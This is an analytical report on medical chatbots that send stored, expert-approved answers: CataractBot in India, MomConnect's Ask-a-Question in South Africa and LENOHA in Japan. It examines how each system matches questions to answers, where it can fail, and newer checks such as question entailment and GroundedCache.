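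The approvals also hide some of the disagreement. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, one surgeon approved a draft on hair washing that differed from the surgeon's own usual advice. A hospital that looked only for conflicting corrections would miss such cases.

### Separate answers for each surgeon

One fix that Sachdeva and colleagues propose is to divide part of the library by doctor. CataractBot has a record of who will operate on each patient, so it could use only that surgeon's advice on washing hair. Surgeons' preferences would then no longer overwrite each other, and the escalation doctor could see what the operating surgeon normally recommends.

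The drawback is that each surgeon has to build up a separate set of answers. If patients ask a question 44 times a year and four surgeons share the operations equally, each surgeon's answer gets used 11 times. At the timings from the Sankara experiment, that saves just enough time to make up for five minutes of work on an answer that replaces a live check. A question that comes up 20 times a year would justify the work on one shared answer but not on four separate ones. The hospital would therefore do better to share answers about phone numbers, forms and fasting, and keep separate answers only where surgeons differ.

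Fill-in-the-blank answers would do this with less work. The hospital would store one sentence about washing hair, with a gap for the number of days, and each of the four surgeons would fill in the number once instead of approving a separate text. This works well for waiting times but less well for questions such as whether the patient may eat oily food, where one surgeon says yes and another says no and gives a reason.

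A sheet with four different numbers would also show the surgeons where they disagree. They might then settle on one number, which would be better than listing four if the difference has no medical basis. If the answers stay separate, patients who compare instructions in the waiting room will still hear different rules.

### Settling disagreements by vote or by date

The same research group tried voting on answers in a related system for community health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. *ASHABot* (2024) covers 20 of these workers and 15 nurse-midwives, who answered the questions that the chatbot could not. The software sent out an answer only after three nurse-midwives agreed on it. In three and a half months it forwarded 264 questions, and the nurse-midwives sent 788 messages in response. They agreed on answers to 19 questions, after an average of 59 hours, by which time the health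 workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

The main obstacle was a shortage of replies, since each question got only 2.28 on average. Jain's slides, *DILBot*, show a later version that asks ten nurse-midwives at once and adds more every hour, up to 30. Software then checks their replies for conflicts and takes the majority view. Jain gives no results for this version. In a hospital with five surgeons, one meeting could settle the answers faster than a vote on each incoming question.

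Jain also lists ways to handle new information that contradicts old information in the library. A model can rewrite the affected passages, or the software can date each expert's answer to show which is newer. Dates help when a fact has changed, such as the hospital's phone number, but not when two surgeons disagree. Every patient would then get the advice of whichever surgeon made a correction most recently.

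### Reusing approved answers without another check

The repairs so far would reduce corrections, but staff would still have to check every reply, which would take a lot of time if the hospital offered CataractBot to everyone. Ramjee and colleagues report that the hospital performs more than 50 cataract operations a day. In the deployment, patients and their attendants asked an average of about five questions per operation, counting families who signed up but never wrote. At that rate, staff would have about 250 replies to check each day. By the senior surgeon's estimate, checking them would take more than an hour, and correcting 15% of them would take roughly another hour.

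Sachdeva and colleagues therefore suggest a collection of answers that experts have approved repeatedly, which CataractBot could send immediately as already verified. The senior surgeon reviewed corrections, but the best material for this collection is the 1,347 replies in the logs that doctors and coordinators approved unchanged. These replies had little value as source material, because GPT-4 had written them from the hospital's documents, but they are far more useful if the service sends stored answers word for word. Repeated approval is also better evidence than a single approval, especially if it comes from different surgeons.

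CataractBot could also send such answers before patients ask. Their questions followed a predictable pattern and peaked the day before surgery. That afternoon, the hospital could send the rules on food and medicines instead of the four o'clock reminder that CataractBot was available. This would avoid having to match a stored answer to a new question, but a patient with diabetes might still receive advice written for someone without it.

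The developers have since introduced pre-verified answers, which CataractBot can reuse for later patients. In Ho and Jain's example, a patient writes that her surgery is done and asks whether she can shampoo. CataractBot tells her that it has answered a similar question before, shows her that answer and asks whether it resolves her question. According to Jain's slides, software first removes personal details and checks that the answer could apply to others, then tests whether it fits the new question. This departs from *BYOeB*, the group's open-source code for such chatbots, which requires an expert to verify every response.

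Asking the patient is a sensible way to catch an answer that is plainly about something else, but it does little to catch a wrong answer that sounds relevant. A patient who reads that she should wait ten days will probably tap "Yes", even if her own surgeon wants her to wait two weeks. Ramjee and colleagues had warned in the pilot that a service must match stored answers carefully to the wording of the question and to the kind of patient who asks it.

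Ho and Jain report that by March 2026 CataractBot was running at Sankara's hospitals in Bangalore, Hyderabad and Jaipur. More than 3,000 patients had used it in the previous nine to twelve months, and over 20 doctors were checking its answers to more than 10,000 questions. Jain's slides, from an earlier stage with about 7,500 questions, give an approval rate above 90%. Microsoft Research's *HealthBots* (2023), a project page last updated in May 2026, also lists chatbots for cancer patients in Manipal and for Sankara's patients with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes.

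Neither the talk nor the slides report how many questions a pre-verified answer now resolves, or how often such an answer is wrong for the patient. The approval rate can't provide these figures, because if patients accept stored answers without a doctor seeing the exchange, the people who tap "Yes" or "No" never review those cases.

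## MomConnect: government-approved answers for mothers in South Africa

CataractBot's advice on washing hair varied because several surgeons added their own preferences to one library. MomConnect, South Africa's free national messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers, has a single authority for its stored answers, the national health department. The service has run since August 2014. According to the department's website, a woman joins with her clinic's code and her due date. She then receives advice suited to her stage of pregnancy and can send in questions.

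After MomConnect moved to WhatsApp, women sent it over 1,000 questions a day, according to *The Power of Dialogue* by Reach Digital Health, the South African organisation that runs the service with the department. *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa* (Verma, 2022) describes a helpdesk of three people who received more than 1,200 messages a day at peak times. If all three worked eight hours, they had at most 72 seconds of staff time per message. Some women waited hours for a reply, and Verma gives the example of a woman who cannot feel her baby move.

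The operators already searched a collection of standard responses and forwarded one that fitted the question. If none did, a midwife wrote a reply. Ask-a-Question automates this search. IDinsight, which does data work for governments and charities, built it for MomConnect.

### Reasons for sending stored text

IDinsight developed the first version in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when few people would have trusted a model to write medical advice. The developers also ruled out AI services run by other companies because of privacy rules: women's messages can contain names and medical details, and the data had to stay in South Africa. One of the developers explains this in *Ask-A-Question*, a 2023 talk at PyCon DE.

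By 2024, generated answers were a viable alternative to stored ones. In *Why "Ask A Question"?*, IDinsight's chief data scientist, Ravinutala (2024), still prefers stored answers because an invented one could kill someone, embarrass the government and damage millions of women's trust in the service. Sending only stored answers also prevents anyone from tricking a model into writing a harmful reply. LENOHA also reuses answers verbatim, but in a single clinic.

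Ravinutala promises answers that are "a hundred percent accurate", but stored text can guarantee only the wording and doesn't prevent false matches.

### Writing and changing a card

IDinsight calls each vetted answer a content card. The department and Reach Digital Health wrote cards for the most common questions, health professionals vetted them, and the government approved them. In 2023 MomConnect had fewer than 200 cards for the whole country, according to the PyCon DE talk. By comparison, CataractBot's senior surgeon added 205 answers in 24 weeks at one hospital.

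The department can take a long time to approve each card because it has few cards and many users. Reach Digital Health reports that Ask-a-Question had handled over 880,000 questions by 2025, or about 4,400 for each of 200 cards. Checking 4,400 drafts at the Sankara doctors' average of 27.9 seconds would take 34 hours. Even if only half the questions had a suitable card, clinicians could spend up to 17 hours on each card before approval took longer than live checks.

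Content managers can add, edit and delete cards in an administration app, so when medical guidance changes, one edit corrects the answer for every woman who asks afterwards. Neither Ravinutala nor the speaker at PyCon DE says who must revise an outdated card, or whether the department must approve the new wording. If a content manager changes a dose without the department's agreement, the original approval no longer covers that card.

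Each added language means more review work. The department sends text messages in South Africa's 11 official languages but WhatsApp messages only in English. Writing 200 cards in all 11 languages would produce 2,200 versions, and a change in guidance could mean checking 11 versions of the same card.

### How the first version matched words

A woman types her question in her own words, often with spelling mistakes. The software corrects misspelt words and gives words the meaning that fits the subject, so "delivery" means birth. It then compares the message with every card and shows the five closest. She picks one, reads the full text and says whether it answered her question. If it didn't, she can forward the question to the helpdesk.

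Women phrase their questions so differently from the cards that a search for shared words would have worked poorly. The developers instead represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar words close together, and trained these representations on MomConnect's messages. They scored each card by its word mover's distance, the shortest total distance needed to move the question's words to the card's words.

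Suppose the question is "sore tummy" and the card, for simplicity, consists of "stomach pain". Each word carries half the weight. If "sore" lies 0.4 from "pain" and "tummy" lies 0.2 from "stomach", the distance is

½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.3.

The software repeats this for every card and ranks the cards with the smallest distances first. If a card has more words than the question, the calculation splits the weight of a question word among several words on the card.

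This method can match "tummy" to "stomach" without any examples of correct matches, but it ignores word order. "The pain stopped and the bleeding started" gets the same score on every card as "the bleeding stopped and the pain started".

IDinsight also tried BERT, an early language model from Google, which it trained with four or five invented questions per card. Both methods put the right card among the top five for 62% of test messages, and the developers chose the word-based one because it was cheaper to run.

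*Towards Automating Healthcare Question Answering in a Noisy Multilingual Low-Resource Setting* (Daniel, Brink and colleagues, 2019) had earlier reported much better results on messages to a South African maternal helpdesk. The best model, trained on 90,000 samples, ranked the right one of 126 standard answers first in 62% of cases and among the top five in almost 90%. The test messages differed, so the comparison is rough. IDinsight gave up some accuracy by rejecting this kind of training, because it lacked questions labelled with the right card and because a model trained on a fixed list of answers is too rigid for a library whose editors keep adding and removing cards.

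### The version built on language models

*Breaking language barriers with IDinsight’s generative AI tool* (Verma and You, 2024) explains that GPT-3.5 led IDinsight to redesign Ask-a-Question. IDinsight hoped the new version would answer perhaps 90% of people instantly instead of 60%, support languages such as Zulu and Xhosa, and let users clarify their questions in a conversation. It released this version as open-source software in February 2024.

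The software now uses a language model to match the whole question to cards by meaning. IDinsight's project page, *Ask A Question*, also lists a separate function that uses retrieval-augmented generation to write a custom reply from the closest cards. The early version could not generate answers, and organisations using the later one have to switch this function on. Ravinutala warns that doing so means accepting some hallucinations.

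In August 2024, Ravinutala wrote that MomConnect's users received the best matching content from the database. Later descriptions are less precise. *AI-Powered Personalisation at Scale* (2026), an abstract from Reach Digital Health, calls the responses "tailored", and Reach's article describes a chatbot that can ask a few clarifying questions before it answers. The department's website still describes a system that suggests answers to frequently asked questions. MomConnect therefore probably still sends cards, possibly after a short exchange, but no published account makes clear whether a model ever rewrites them.

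### Urgent messages

The first version of Ask-a-Question searched messages for words that suggest an emergency, moved messages with those words up the helpdesk's queue and told the women who sent them to contact their nearest medical provider. According to IDinsight's *Urgency Detection*, the later software compares each message with a list of danger signs, either by similarity or by having a language model score every sign.

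*Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, by Zhao and Samey, describes a small model that IDinsight trained for this task. The symptoms on its list include "bad tummy pain", "baby moves less" and trouble breathing. The team studied the style of about 4,000 real messages, then had Google's Gemini write some 13,000 artificial ones. This avoided sending most women's questions to an outside company. On 3,000 test messages, the model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo but not GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Several of its errors involved ambiguous messages that normally call for a human operator's judgement. Zhao and Samey don't say whether MomConnect adopted the model.

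Reach Digital Health reports 85% accuracy in detecting urgency, but readers can infer little from this about how many emergencies the software misses. If 150 of 1,000 messages are urgent, software that never raises an alarm is right 85% of the time, with zero recall. Software that catches all 150 and raises 150 false alarms is also right 85% of the time, with 100% recall. An urgent share of 15% is realistic, since Reach counted about 100,000 urgent queries by May 2025 and the 2026 abstract gives over 600,000 questions by the same month.

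### The published results

IDinsight, which built Ask-a-Question, and Reach, which runs it, are the only sources for its performance.

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Right card in the top five, past chats | about 65% | Verma |
| Right card in the top five, test messages | 62% | PyCon DE |
| Positive feedback from early users | 58% | PyCon DE |
| Reduction in helpdesk workload | 60% | Verma and You |
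| Accuracy of matching by 2025 | 83% | Reach Digital Health |

The partners had agreed to go ahead if the right card appeared in the top five at least half the time. That is a low threshold for medical advice, but a woman who saw five unsuitable titles could still turn to the helpdesk. The rise to 83% probably reflects the switch to language models, but Reach doesn't say whether that figure is for the first card or the top five, and nobody has published results for both versions on the same messages.

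The 58% is the share of feedback that was positive. The speaker at PyCon DE misread it as the share of questions that Ask-a-Question had instantly answered. If 1,000 women asked questions and 200 gave feedback, 116 positive responses would make 58%, but the outcomes for the other 800 women would be unknown. A woman who gave positive feedback may also have read the wrong card without realising it.

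Verma and You don't explain how they got the 60% cut in workload. They also write that 60% of people get instant answers, so the workload figure may come from the same user feedback rather than a count of the staff's work. The helpdesk was still busy in 2024, when it received 40,000 messages a month and Ask-a-Question received 38,000, according to Bizcommunity's *MomConnect celebrates 10 years of transforming maternal and child health in SA*. The helpdesk's earlier peak of 1,200 messages a day would be 36,000 a month.

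Ask-a-Question may still have saved a great deal of work. Women may ask more when they expect a quick reply, and one conversation with a nurse can take many messages. But the staff evidently had many questions left to answer.

The only cost figure covers all of MomConnect. ITU's *MomConnect*, a project page of the UN's telecommunications agency, puts maintenance at about $0.38 per user per year, or roughly $106,000 a year for 280,000 users. If all of that went to answering the 38,000 questions a month, each answer would cost about 23 cents. It is unclear from the page whether maintenance includes the helpdesk's wages, so the actual cost could be higher or much lower.

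The evaluations listed on Reach Digital Health's programme page, *MomConnect*, cover the scheduled messages, the programme as a whole and a separate symptom checker, but not Ask-a-Question. Reach's abstract reports that 96% of mothers who used MomConnect attended antenatal care, compared with 76% nationally, but that comparison can't show what Ask-a-Question contributed.

### Missing cards and the week of pregnancy

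A question with no suitable card gets no useful answer from the software. At MomConnect, the department's operators can take the question, though the woman waits longer. IDinsight also designed Ask-a-Question for helplines without such staff, including a COVID-19 service that Reach launched in 2020. On those helplines, a missing card could mean no answer at all. Other maternal services handle such questions with more nurses or with generated text.

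Sometimes a card covers the question but is too general. Reach gives the example of a woman who writes "pain in my belly". At seven weeks, the pain could be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. At 33 weeks, it could be early labour. A single card has to mention both, although most women who read it will have neither.

The reply to urgent messages can have the same weakness. In NPR's *A robot answers questions about health*, a woman 39 weeks pregnant reports a slightly pink discharge. The system replies that it "might be serious" and directs her to a health provider in an emergency. Such a discharge is often a normal sign late in pregnancy that labour is near, but would be more worrying at 20 weeks. The caution is defensible, but the reply does not reflect the week she gave.

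Stored answers could be more specific. MomConnect already uses each woman's due date to time its regular messages. The department could approve separate cards on belly pain for early pregnancy, late pregnancy and the weeks after birth, and the software could use the due date to choose between them. If 50 cards each needed three versions, the department would have 100 more texts to approve. Carnegie Mellon University describes a maternal chatbot that treats identical symptoms differently by stage, though it generates some of its answers. The software would still have to ask whether the baby had arrived early.

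### Choosing the next card to write

Ask-a-Question's dashboard groups users' questions by topic, tracks which topics are growing and highlights missing content. It also collects feedback on each card, so editors can see which cards women find outdated or confusing. After writing a new card, a content manager can type in sample questions to check that the card appears in the results.

Suppose 40 women a week ask about a new vaccine and none of the cards covers it. The dashboard should alert the editors to the topic, and a new card could spare the helpdesk 40 replies a week. But frequency alone is a poor guide, because a rare question about a dangerous symptom may deserve a card sooner than a common one about what to pack for hospital. Women who give up without leaving feedback are also easy to miss. Ravinutala explains what the dashboard can do but gives no example of a card MomConnect added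 because of it.

### MomConnect in 2026

MomConnect is still running. *WSIS Prizes honour top tech solutions for digital development* (Gibson, 2026) reported in July 2026 that it had won an ITU award. According to the ITU's project page, MomConnect has supported 5.2 million mothers since its launch, has over 280,000 active users a month, and has a helpdesk staffed by human operators, with AI sorting the messages. Reach Digital Health is handing the technology over to the health department in stages, and the national treasury is expected to fund it eventually. The department would then control both the medical guidance and the software that holds the cards, which should make it easier to update the two together.

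Reach also wants to use language models to adapt messages to each woman and to collect information from her in conversation, according to Agency Fund's *Reach Digital Health*. If a model rewrites a government-approved card for one woman, she will read wording that the government has not approved.

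## LENOHA: a Japanese system that never generates clinical text

LENOHA avoids unapproved medical wording by never passing medical questions to its language model. Sato and colleagues built it for patients awaiting a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy. The name stands for "Low Energy, No Hallucination, Leave No One Behind Architecture". "No one" includes people in places such as Nagasaki Prefecture, where about 110,000 people live on 51 islands, often far from a specialist. The whole system runs on a laptop with a consumer graphics card, so it works without an internet connection and patients' messages never leave the clinic.

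LENOHA's answers, unlike MomConnect's government-approved cards, come from the specialists who do the procedures. Under their supervision, the team collected about 4,000 questions on tooth extraction and 1,600 on gastroscopy. The tooth extraction questions fall into 28 categories, from anaesthesia to the removal of stitches, with an average of about 140 questions in each. Many questions in both sets are different ways of asking the same thing, so a patient's own words will probably resemble at least one of them.

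LENOHA sorts messages into clinical questions and small talk. A message counts as clinical if the patient expects medical or practical information, including what the procedure costs. "I am nervous" is small talk, but "Are there any ways to ease my nerves?" is a clinical question. LENOHA answers clinical questions with a stored answer, word for word, and sends small talk to Swallow-8B, a small Japanese language model, which writes a short, friendly reply.

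### From a message to a similarity score

The sorting depends on a sentence encoder, which turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The best encoder in the tests, E5-large-instruct, belongs to a family described in *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024). Its developers first trained it on about a billion pairs of related texts so that the embeddings of paired texts were closer together than those of unrelated texts. They then refined it on about 1.6 million more examples, including duplicate questions from Quora.

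LENOHA embeds all its stored questions in advance. When a message arrives, it embeds that too and calculates the cosine similarity between the message *a* and each stored question *b*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides that sum by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the result.

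Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough for an invented example. Suppose a patient writes "Can I have some water tonight?" and the encoder turns this into (0.6, 0.8, 0). The stored question "May I drink water the evening before?" is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and "Can I drive home after the exam?" is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). All three lists have length 1, so the similarities are

- water: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
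- driving: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.48 + 0 × 0.64 = 0.744.

LENOHA compares the highest score, 0.96, with a threshold, which is 0.905 for gastroscopy. The score is higher, so the patient gets the stored answer about water. If she instead writes that there is a great bakery in her neighbourhood, the highest score might be 0.84. LENOHA then treats the message as small talk, and Swallow-8B might ask her what she recommends there.

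According to the Hugging Face model card for *multilingual e5 base*, a smaller encoder in the same family, scores normally fall between 0.7 and 1.0, and only their order matters. Even unrelated texts can score above 0.7, so a score of 0.905 doesn't mean the match has a 90.5% chance of being right.

### How the team set the threshold

For each procedure, Sato and colleagues used 400 validation messages, half clinical and half small talk. They chose the threshold with the highest Youden index,

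J = recall + specificity − 1,

where recall is the share of clinical questions that LENOHA recognises and specificity is the share of small talk that it recognises. At 0.905, it recognised 199 of the 200 clinical questions about gastroscopy and 196 of the 200 pieces of small talk, so J was 0.995 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.975. The threshold for tooth extraction was almost the same, at 0.904.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this method includes a hidden judgement about how serious each kind of error is. When half the messages are clinical, as here, the index weights both kinds equally. But a patient who asks about numbness and gets small talk may be in trouble, while one who mentions the holidays and gets an answer about appointments is only puzzled. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* says, in discussing diagnostic tests, that deciding which error matters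 more is a clinical decision, not a statistical one.

### Seven errors in 400 messages

The final test used 200 new messages per procedure, again half clinical and half small talk. The team compared four encoders with two large commercial models from spring 2025, which only had to label each message as clinical or small talk.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical questions taken for small talk | Small talk taken for clinical questions |
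|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 87.3% | 14 | 37 |
| MiniLM | 94.0% | 15 | 9 |
| E5-large | 94.8% | 10 | 11 |
| E5-large-instruct | 98.3% | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0 | 0 |

E5-large-instruct made seven errors and GPT-4o six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sato and colleagues conclude that the small encoder matches the large models on this task. That is fair for total errors, but all six of GPT-4o's were of the harmless kind. For instance, it labelled "The receptionist was very kind" as a clinical question. E5-large-instruct missed three real questions:

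- "Are there any medical conditions for which I should be cautious?"
- "Should I remove my dentures?"
- "What should I do if I experience numbness in my tongue or lips?"

Three misses in 200 is a rate of 1.5%, though with so few messages the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 4%. Real patients also send a different mix of messages. Only about one in ten messages from CataractBot's users was small talk. With that mix, 1,000 messages would include about 900 clinical questions, and LENOHA would mistake 13 or 14 of them for small talk. It would make the harmless error, mistaking small talk for a clinical question, only about twice.

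The test was probably easier than real use. AI models drafted the messages and specialists checked them, so none came from patients. The instructions to the models, described in Sato and colleagues' 2025 preprint, required clinical questions to be in grammatical standard Japanese, without dialect, and to cover a list of topics that closely follows the FAQ's own categories. Questions on topics missing from the FAQ were therefore unlikely to appear. The instructions for small talk ruled out anxiety, which would exclude borderline messages such as "I am nervous". The two specialists agreed on every label, which also suggests that few messages were hard to classify.

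The team used one set of AI models to write the validation messages and another to write the test messages, and even this change affected the weaker encoders. From validation to test, SBERT's accuracy on gastroscopy fell from 92.8% to 83.5%, while MiniLM's on tooth extraction rose from 78.8% to 91.5%. E5-large-instruct's accuracy hardly changed, which is encouraging, but messages from real patients, with typing errors and local dialect, would be a bigger change than switching AI models.

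### Recognising a question is not the same as answering it

The 98.3% measures only whether LENOHA put each message in the right group, not whether the patient received the right answer. If a patient asks about her tablets and receives the stored answer about water, this is still scored as a success, because LENOHA recognised a clinical question.

Sato and colleagues do not report testing whether the stored answers fitted the questions. LENOHA recognised 197 of the 200 clinical questions in the test. If it picked the right answer for 90% of those, about 177 patients would get the right answer, 20 would get a wrong one and the other three would get small talk, but the reported accuracy would still be 98.3%. The specialists had already read every test question, so judging the returned answers too would have taken them only modest extra work. Outsiders can't easily do this because the FAQ is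 not public.

Matching is usually much harder than recognition. The first version of Ask-a-Question put the right card among its top five for only 62% of test messages, although it used an older technique and LENOHA has far more phrasings to match against. Embeddings are also poor at capturing small words that reverse the meaning. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "Evidence of tumour" with "No evidence of tumour" using three encoders and found similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. For "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes", the scores were 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. LENOHA uses a different encoder, but a patient who writes that she does not have diabetes could plausibly get the answer for someone who does.

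A higher threshold doesn't fully solve this. Software companies have studied the trade-off in semantic caches, which reuse a chatbot's earlier answers when a new question is similar enough. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested such a cache on pairs of Quora questions. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of reused answers did not properly address the new question. With a second model to rerank the matches and a threshold of 0.97, the share fell to 3%, but the cache then found a match for only about a fifth of the questions it could have answered. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work that found heavy overlap between the scores for right and wrong matches, so no single cutoff separates them cleanly.

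A loose threshold can be far worse. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026) set theirs at 0.55 in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* and used a small language model to judge a sample of the matches from two collections of questions. It judged that a complete answer to the old question would also have fully answered the new one in only 2.1% to 3.9% of the sampled matches. With another encoder, the same threshold accepted practically every pair of questions. LENOHA's threshold of 0.905 is much higher, but its encoder also gives higher scores, so the two thresholds can't be compared directly. A clinic that replaces the encoder has to set the threshold again.

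### Below the threshold

LENOHA treats every message below the threshold as small talk, including clinical questions that the FAQ doesn't cover or covers in different words. The question about numbness seems to be covered in different words, since the tooth extraction FAQ has a category for altered sensation. Patients who ask something unusual are therefore the most likely to reach the model that writes its own text.

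This weakens the claim of "no hallucination". In the abstract they submitted in December 2025, Sato and colleagues wrote that the system had "effectively eliminated hallucinations for clinical queries by design". The design does prevent invented answers to the clinical questions it recognises. For those it misses, LENOHA relies on instructions telling Swallow-8B to avoid clinical advice. The team tried the model on 200 pieces of small talk and found nothing clinically unsafe, but reports no test with missed clinical questions, so we don't know what it would tell a patient with a numb tongue. The model also made things up in small talk. When a patient mentioned a funny television show, it replied that it had been watching the show too.

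Sato and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest adjusting the threshold or adding a check for medical keywords. A keyword check might catch "numbness" and "dentures". Adjusting the threshold is harder because lowering it sends fewer clinical questions to Swallow-8B but also accepts weaker matches, so more patients get an answer to a different question. Raising it has the opposite effects.

LENOHA would be safer if it separated the two decisions. It could send a stored answer only when the match is very close, and chat only when the message is clearly harmless. Any other message would go to a member of staff or get a fixed reply telling the patient whom to ask. *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (2022) describes an older chatbot for vaccine questions that already worked partly like this. It used responses that medical experts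 had reviewed, and sent a fixed reply when no match passed its threshold. Fixed replies leave the patient waiting for an answer, and in a small clinic at night there may be nobody to give one, but this is still better than friendly conversation about a symptom.

### Speed and energy

LENOHA processes a clinical question in about 0.10 seconds, using 2.23 milliwatt-hours. A small-talk reply takes 8.5 seconds and 168 milliwatt-hours, about 75 times as much energy. The preprint's abstract gave a 170-fold difference, which contradicted its own table, and the published paper corrects this. The energy figures cover only the graphics card, not the rest of the laptop, which also uses power, including while it waits for messages.

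The energy saving is large as a ratio but tiny in absolute terms. A million clinical questions would use 2.23 kilowatt-hours, and a million small-talk replies would use 168. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 45 cents and about $34, respectively. A million checks at the Sankara doctors' speed and $100 an hour would cost $775,000. Energy is therefore a poor reason to choose stored answers over generated ones. The low hardware requirements matter more, since an island clinic can run the system when the connection fails.

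### Problems that remain with verbatim reuse

Sending stored text rules out invented doses and waiting times, and lets a clinic trace every answer to the entry it came from. The clinic still has to keep those entries up to date. Sato and colleagues don't say whether the many phrasings of a question share one answer or whether each has its own copy. A dentist who changes the advice on painkillers would edit a single text if the answer is shared, but would otherwise have to find every copy, or patients would get old or new advice depending on how they word the question.

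Adding questions to the FAQ can also change the sorting. LENOHA uses the highest similarity score among all stored questions, which a larger FAQ can raise but never lower. Some small talk and some clinical questions with no good match will then pass the threshold they used to fall below. The clinic would need to repeat the threshold test after any large addition, and ideally also check the matches using a stronger method than similarity scoring.

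A stored answer may not suit the patient even when the question matches perfectly. One of LENOHA's stored questions is "Can I take my usual morning medicines on the day of the exam?" The right answer may depend on whether the patient takes a blood thinner, but LENOHA chooses its answer from the message alone. Another stored question is "Do I absolutely have to have it removed?", which the team files under "Requires clinical examination". No dentist could approve a single yes or no in advance for every patient who asks that.

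## Testing whether a stored answer fits a new question

A stored answer suits a new patient only if nothing that affects the answer has changed. Suppose a parent asks a service, "My son is 8 years old and has a temperature of 38.5. What should I do?" and gets an approved answer. If the next parent sends the same message with "weeks" instead of "years", that answer no longer fits.

According to the NHS's *High temperature (fever) in children*, parents can usually look after a feverish child at home, with plenty of fluids and regular checks. But if the child is under three months old and has a temperature of 38°C or higher, parents should call 111, the NHS line for urgent advice. NICE puts these babies in its high-risk group and recommends that a health professional see them face to face within two hours. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *Fever / High Temperature (Babies aged under 3 months)*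 explains that fever at that age is much more likely to come from a serious infection.

The two messages share 15 of their 16 words, so software that compares wording or general meaning will probably rate them as very similar. A third parent might write, "My eight-year-old feels hot and the thermometer says 38 and a half, do we need a doctor?" This message shares few words with the first but should get the same answer. A similarity threshold like LENOHA's, if loose enough to accept the third message, would probably also accept the one about the baby.

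Many parents won't mention the age. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) notes that patients' questions are often short and lack clinical details that a doctor would have to ask about. If a parent writes only "He has 38.5, what do I do?", comparing the question with stored ones can't reveal whether he is a baby.

### Question entailment

An early paper on this problem in medicine came from the US National Library of Medicine. *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman, 2019) defines a new question A as entailing a stored question B if every answer to B also answers A, completely or in part. "Look after him at home" answers the stored question about the 8-year-old but is wrong for the baby, so the baby's question does not entail the stored one, however similar they look.

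Unlike similarity, entailment has a direction. A parent who asks whether a healthy ten-year-old can take ibuprofen can use a full answer to "Which children can take ibuprofen?" But "Yes, he can", though right for the ten-year-old, doesn't answer the general question, because the NHS rules out ibuprofen for babies under three months and children with chickenpox, among others. Cosine similarity gives the same score in both directions, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

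The definition accepts partial answers, which makes it too loose for a service that sends a single reply. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman allowed them so that a search could ignore details, such as the age of a 30-year-old woman who wants cold medicine. "Keep breastfeeding him" is a correct partial answer for the 8-week-old, but a parent who reads only that may not call 111.

The collection used for matching contains 47,457 question-answer pairs from 12 health websites, mostly run by the US National Institutes of Health. Software wrote the questions from the structure of the pages, so the treatment section of a page on torticollis became "What are the treatments for Torticollis?" The example records list the topic, its synonyms, the question type and the source, but not which patients the answer covers or when it was last reviewed.

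The researchers tested entailment on 850 pairs, each combining a real question sent to the library with one from an official FAQ. Their best classifier, a simple statistical model that used features such as shared words and question type, classified 73.2% of the pairs correctly. Always answering "no" would have scored 52.4%. The same classifier had reached 98.6% on questions from doctors, the kind it was trained on. Models trained on about 323,000 pairs of Quora questions scored no more than 53% on the patients' questions, about the same as always answering "no".

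Even the 73.2% is weak evidence about the fever pair, because the researchers built the negative examples from questions that differed in topic or type. The two fever questions share both and differ only in age.

They then combined the classifier with a search engine and tested it on patients' questions from a 2017 competition. The combined system's first answers averaged 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.637 for the best system in the competition. Only a quarter of those answers were at least partly correct. Today's models would surely do much better, but some of the questions would still be hard to match safely. For example, one person with a penicillin allergy asked whether they could take cephalexin for a gum infection. A stored answer about cephalexin for gum infections would match the topic but might not mention the allergy.

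### GroundedCache checks the sources again

Two methods from 2026 add further checks after the similarity score. Both are general systems for reusing a language model's answers, and neither was tested on patients' questions. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes GroundedCache, which fetches passages for every new question even when it has a similar one in store. It reuses the stored answer only if all of these hold:

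- The new question is close enough to the stored one.
- The search fetches largely the same passages as before.
- The passages that both searches fetched come from the same version of the source.
- The new passages support the stored answer.

If any check fails, a model writes a new answer. The overlap between passages is the number of passages both searches fetched divided by the total number of different passages fetched. If each search fetches five and three are the same, the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. To check whether the new passages support the answer, the software normally calculates the share of the answer's content words that appear in them and requires at least 60%. A second model can judge support instead.

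This would catch the fever error if the library had separate pages for babies and older children, because the searches would fetch different passages. But the NHS covers both on one page, so the searches could return the same passages in the same version. Every content word of "Give plenty of fluids and check during the night" also appears there. All four checks would then pass, even though the page supports that answer for other children and not for this baby.

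Shah tested GroundedCache on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that need facts from several documents, and mtRAG, a set of conversations with follow-up questions. An unguarded cache chose stored answers by similarity alone. In some tests, Shah changed numbers in the source documents to make stored answers wrong. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Test | Unguarded: reused | Unguarded: reused and wrong | GroundedCache: reused | GroundedCache: reused and wrong |
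|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact repeats | 41% | 15.5% | 4% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, rephrased | 40% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
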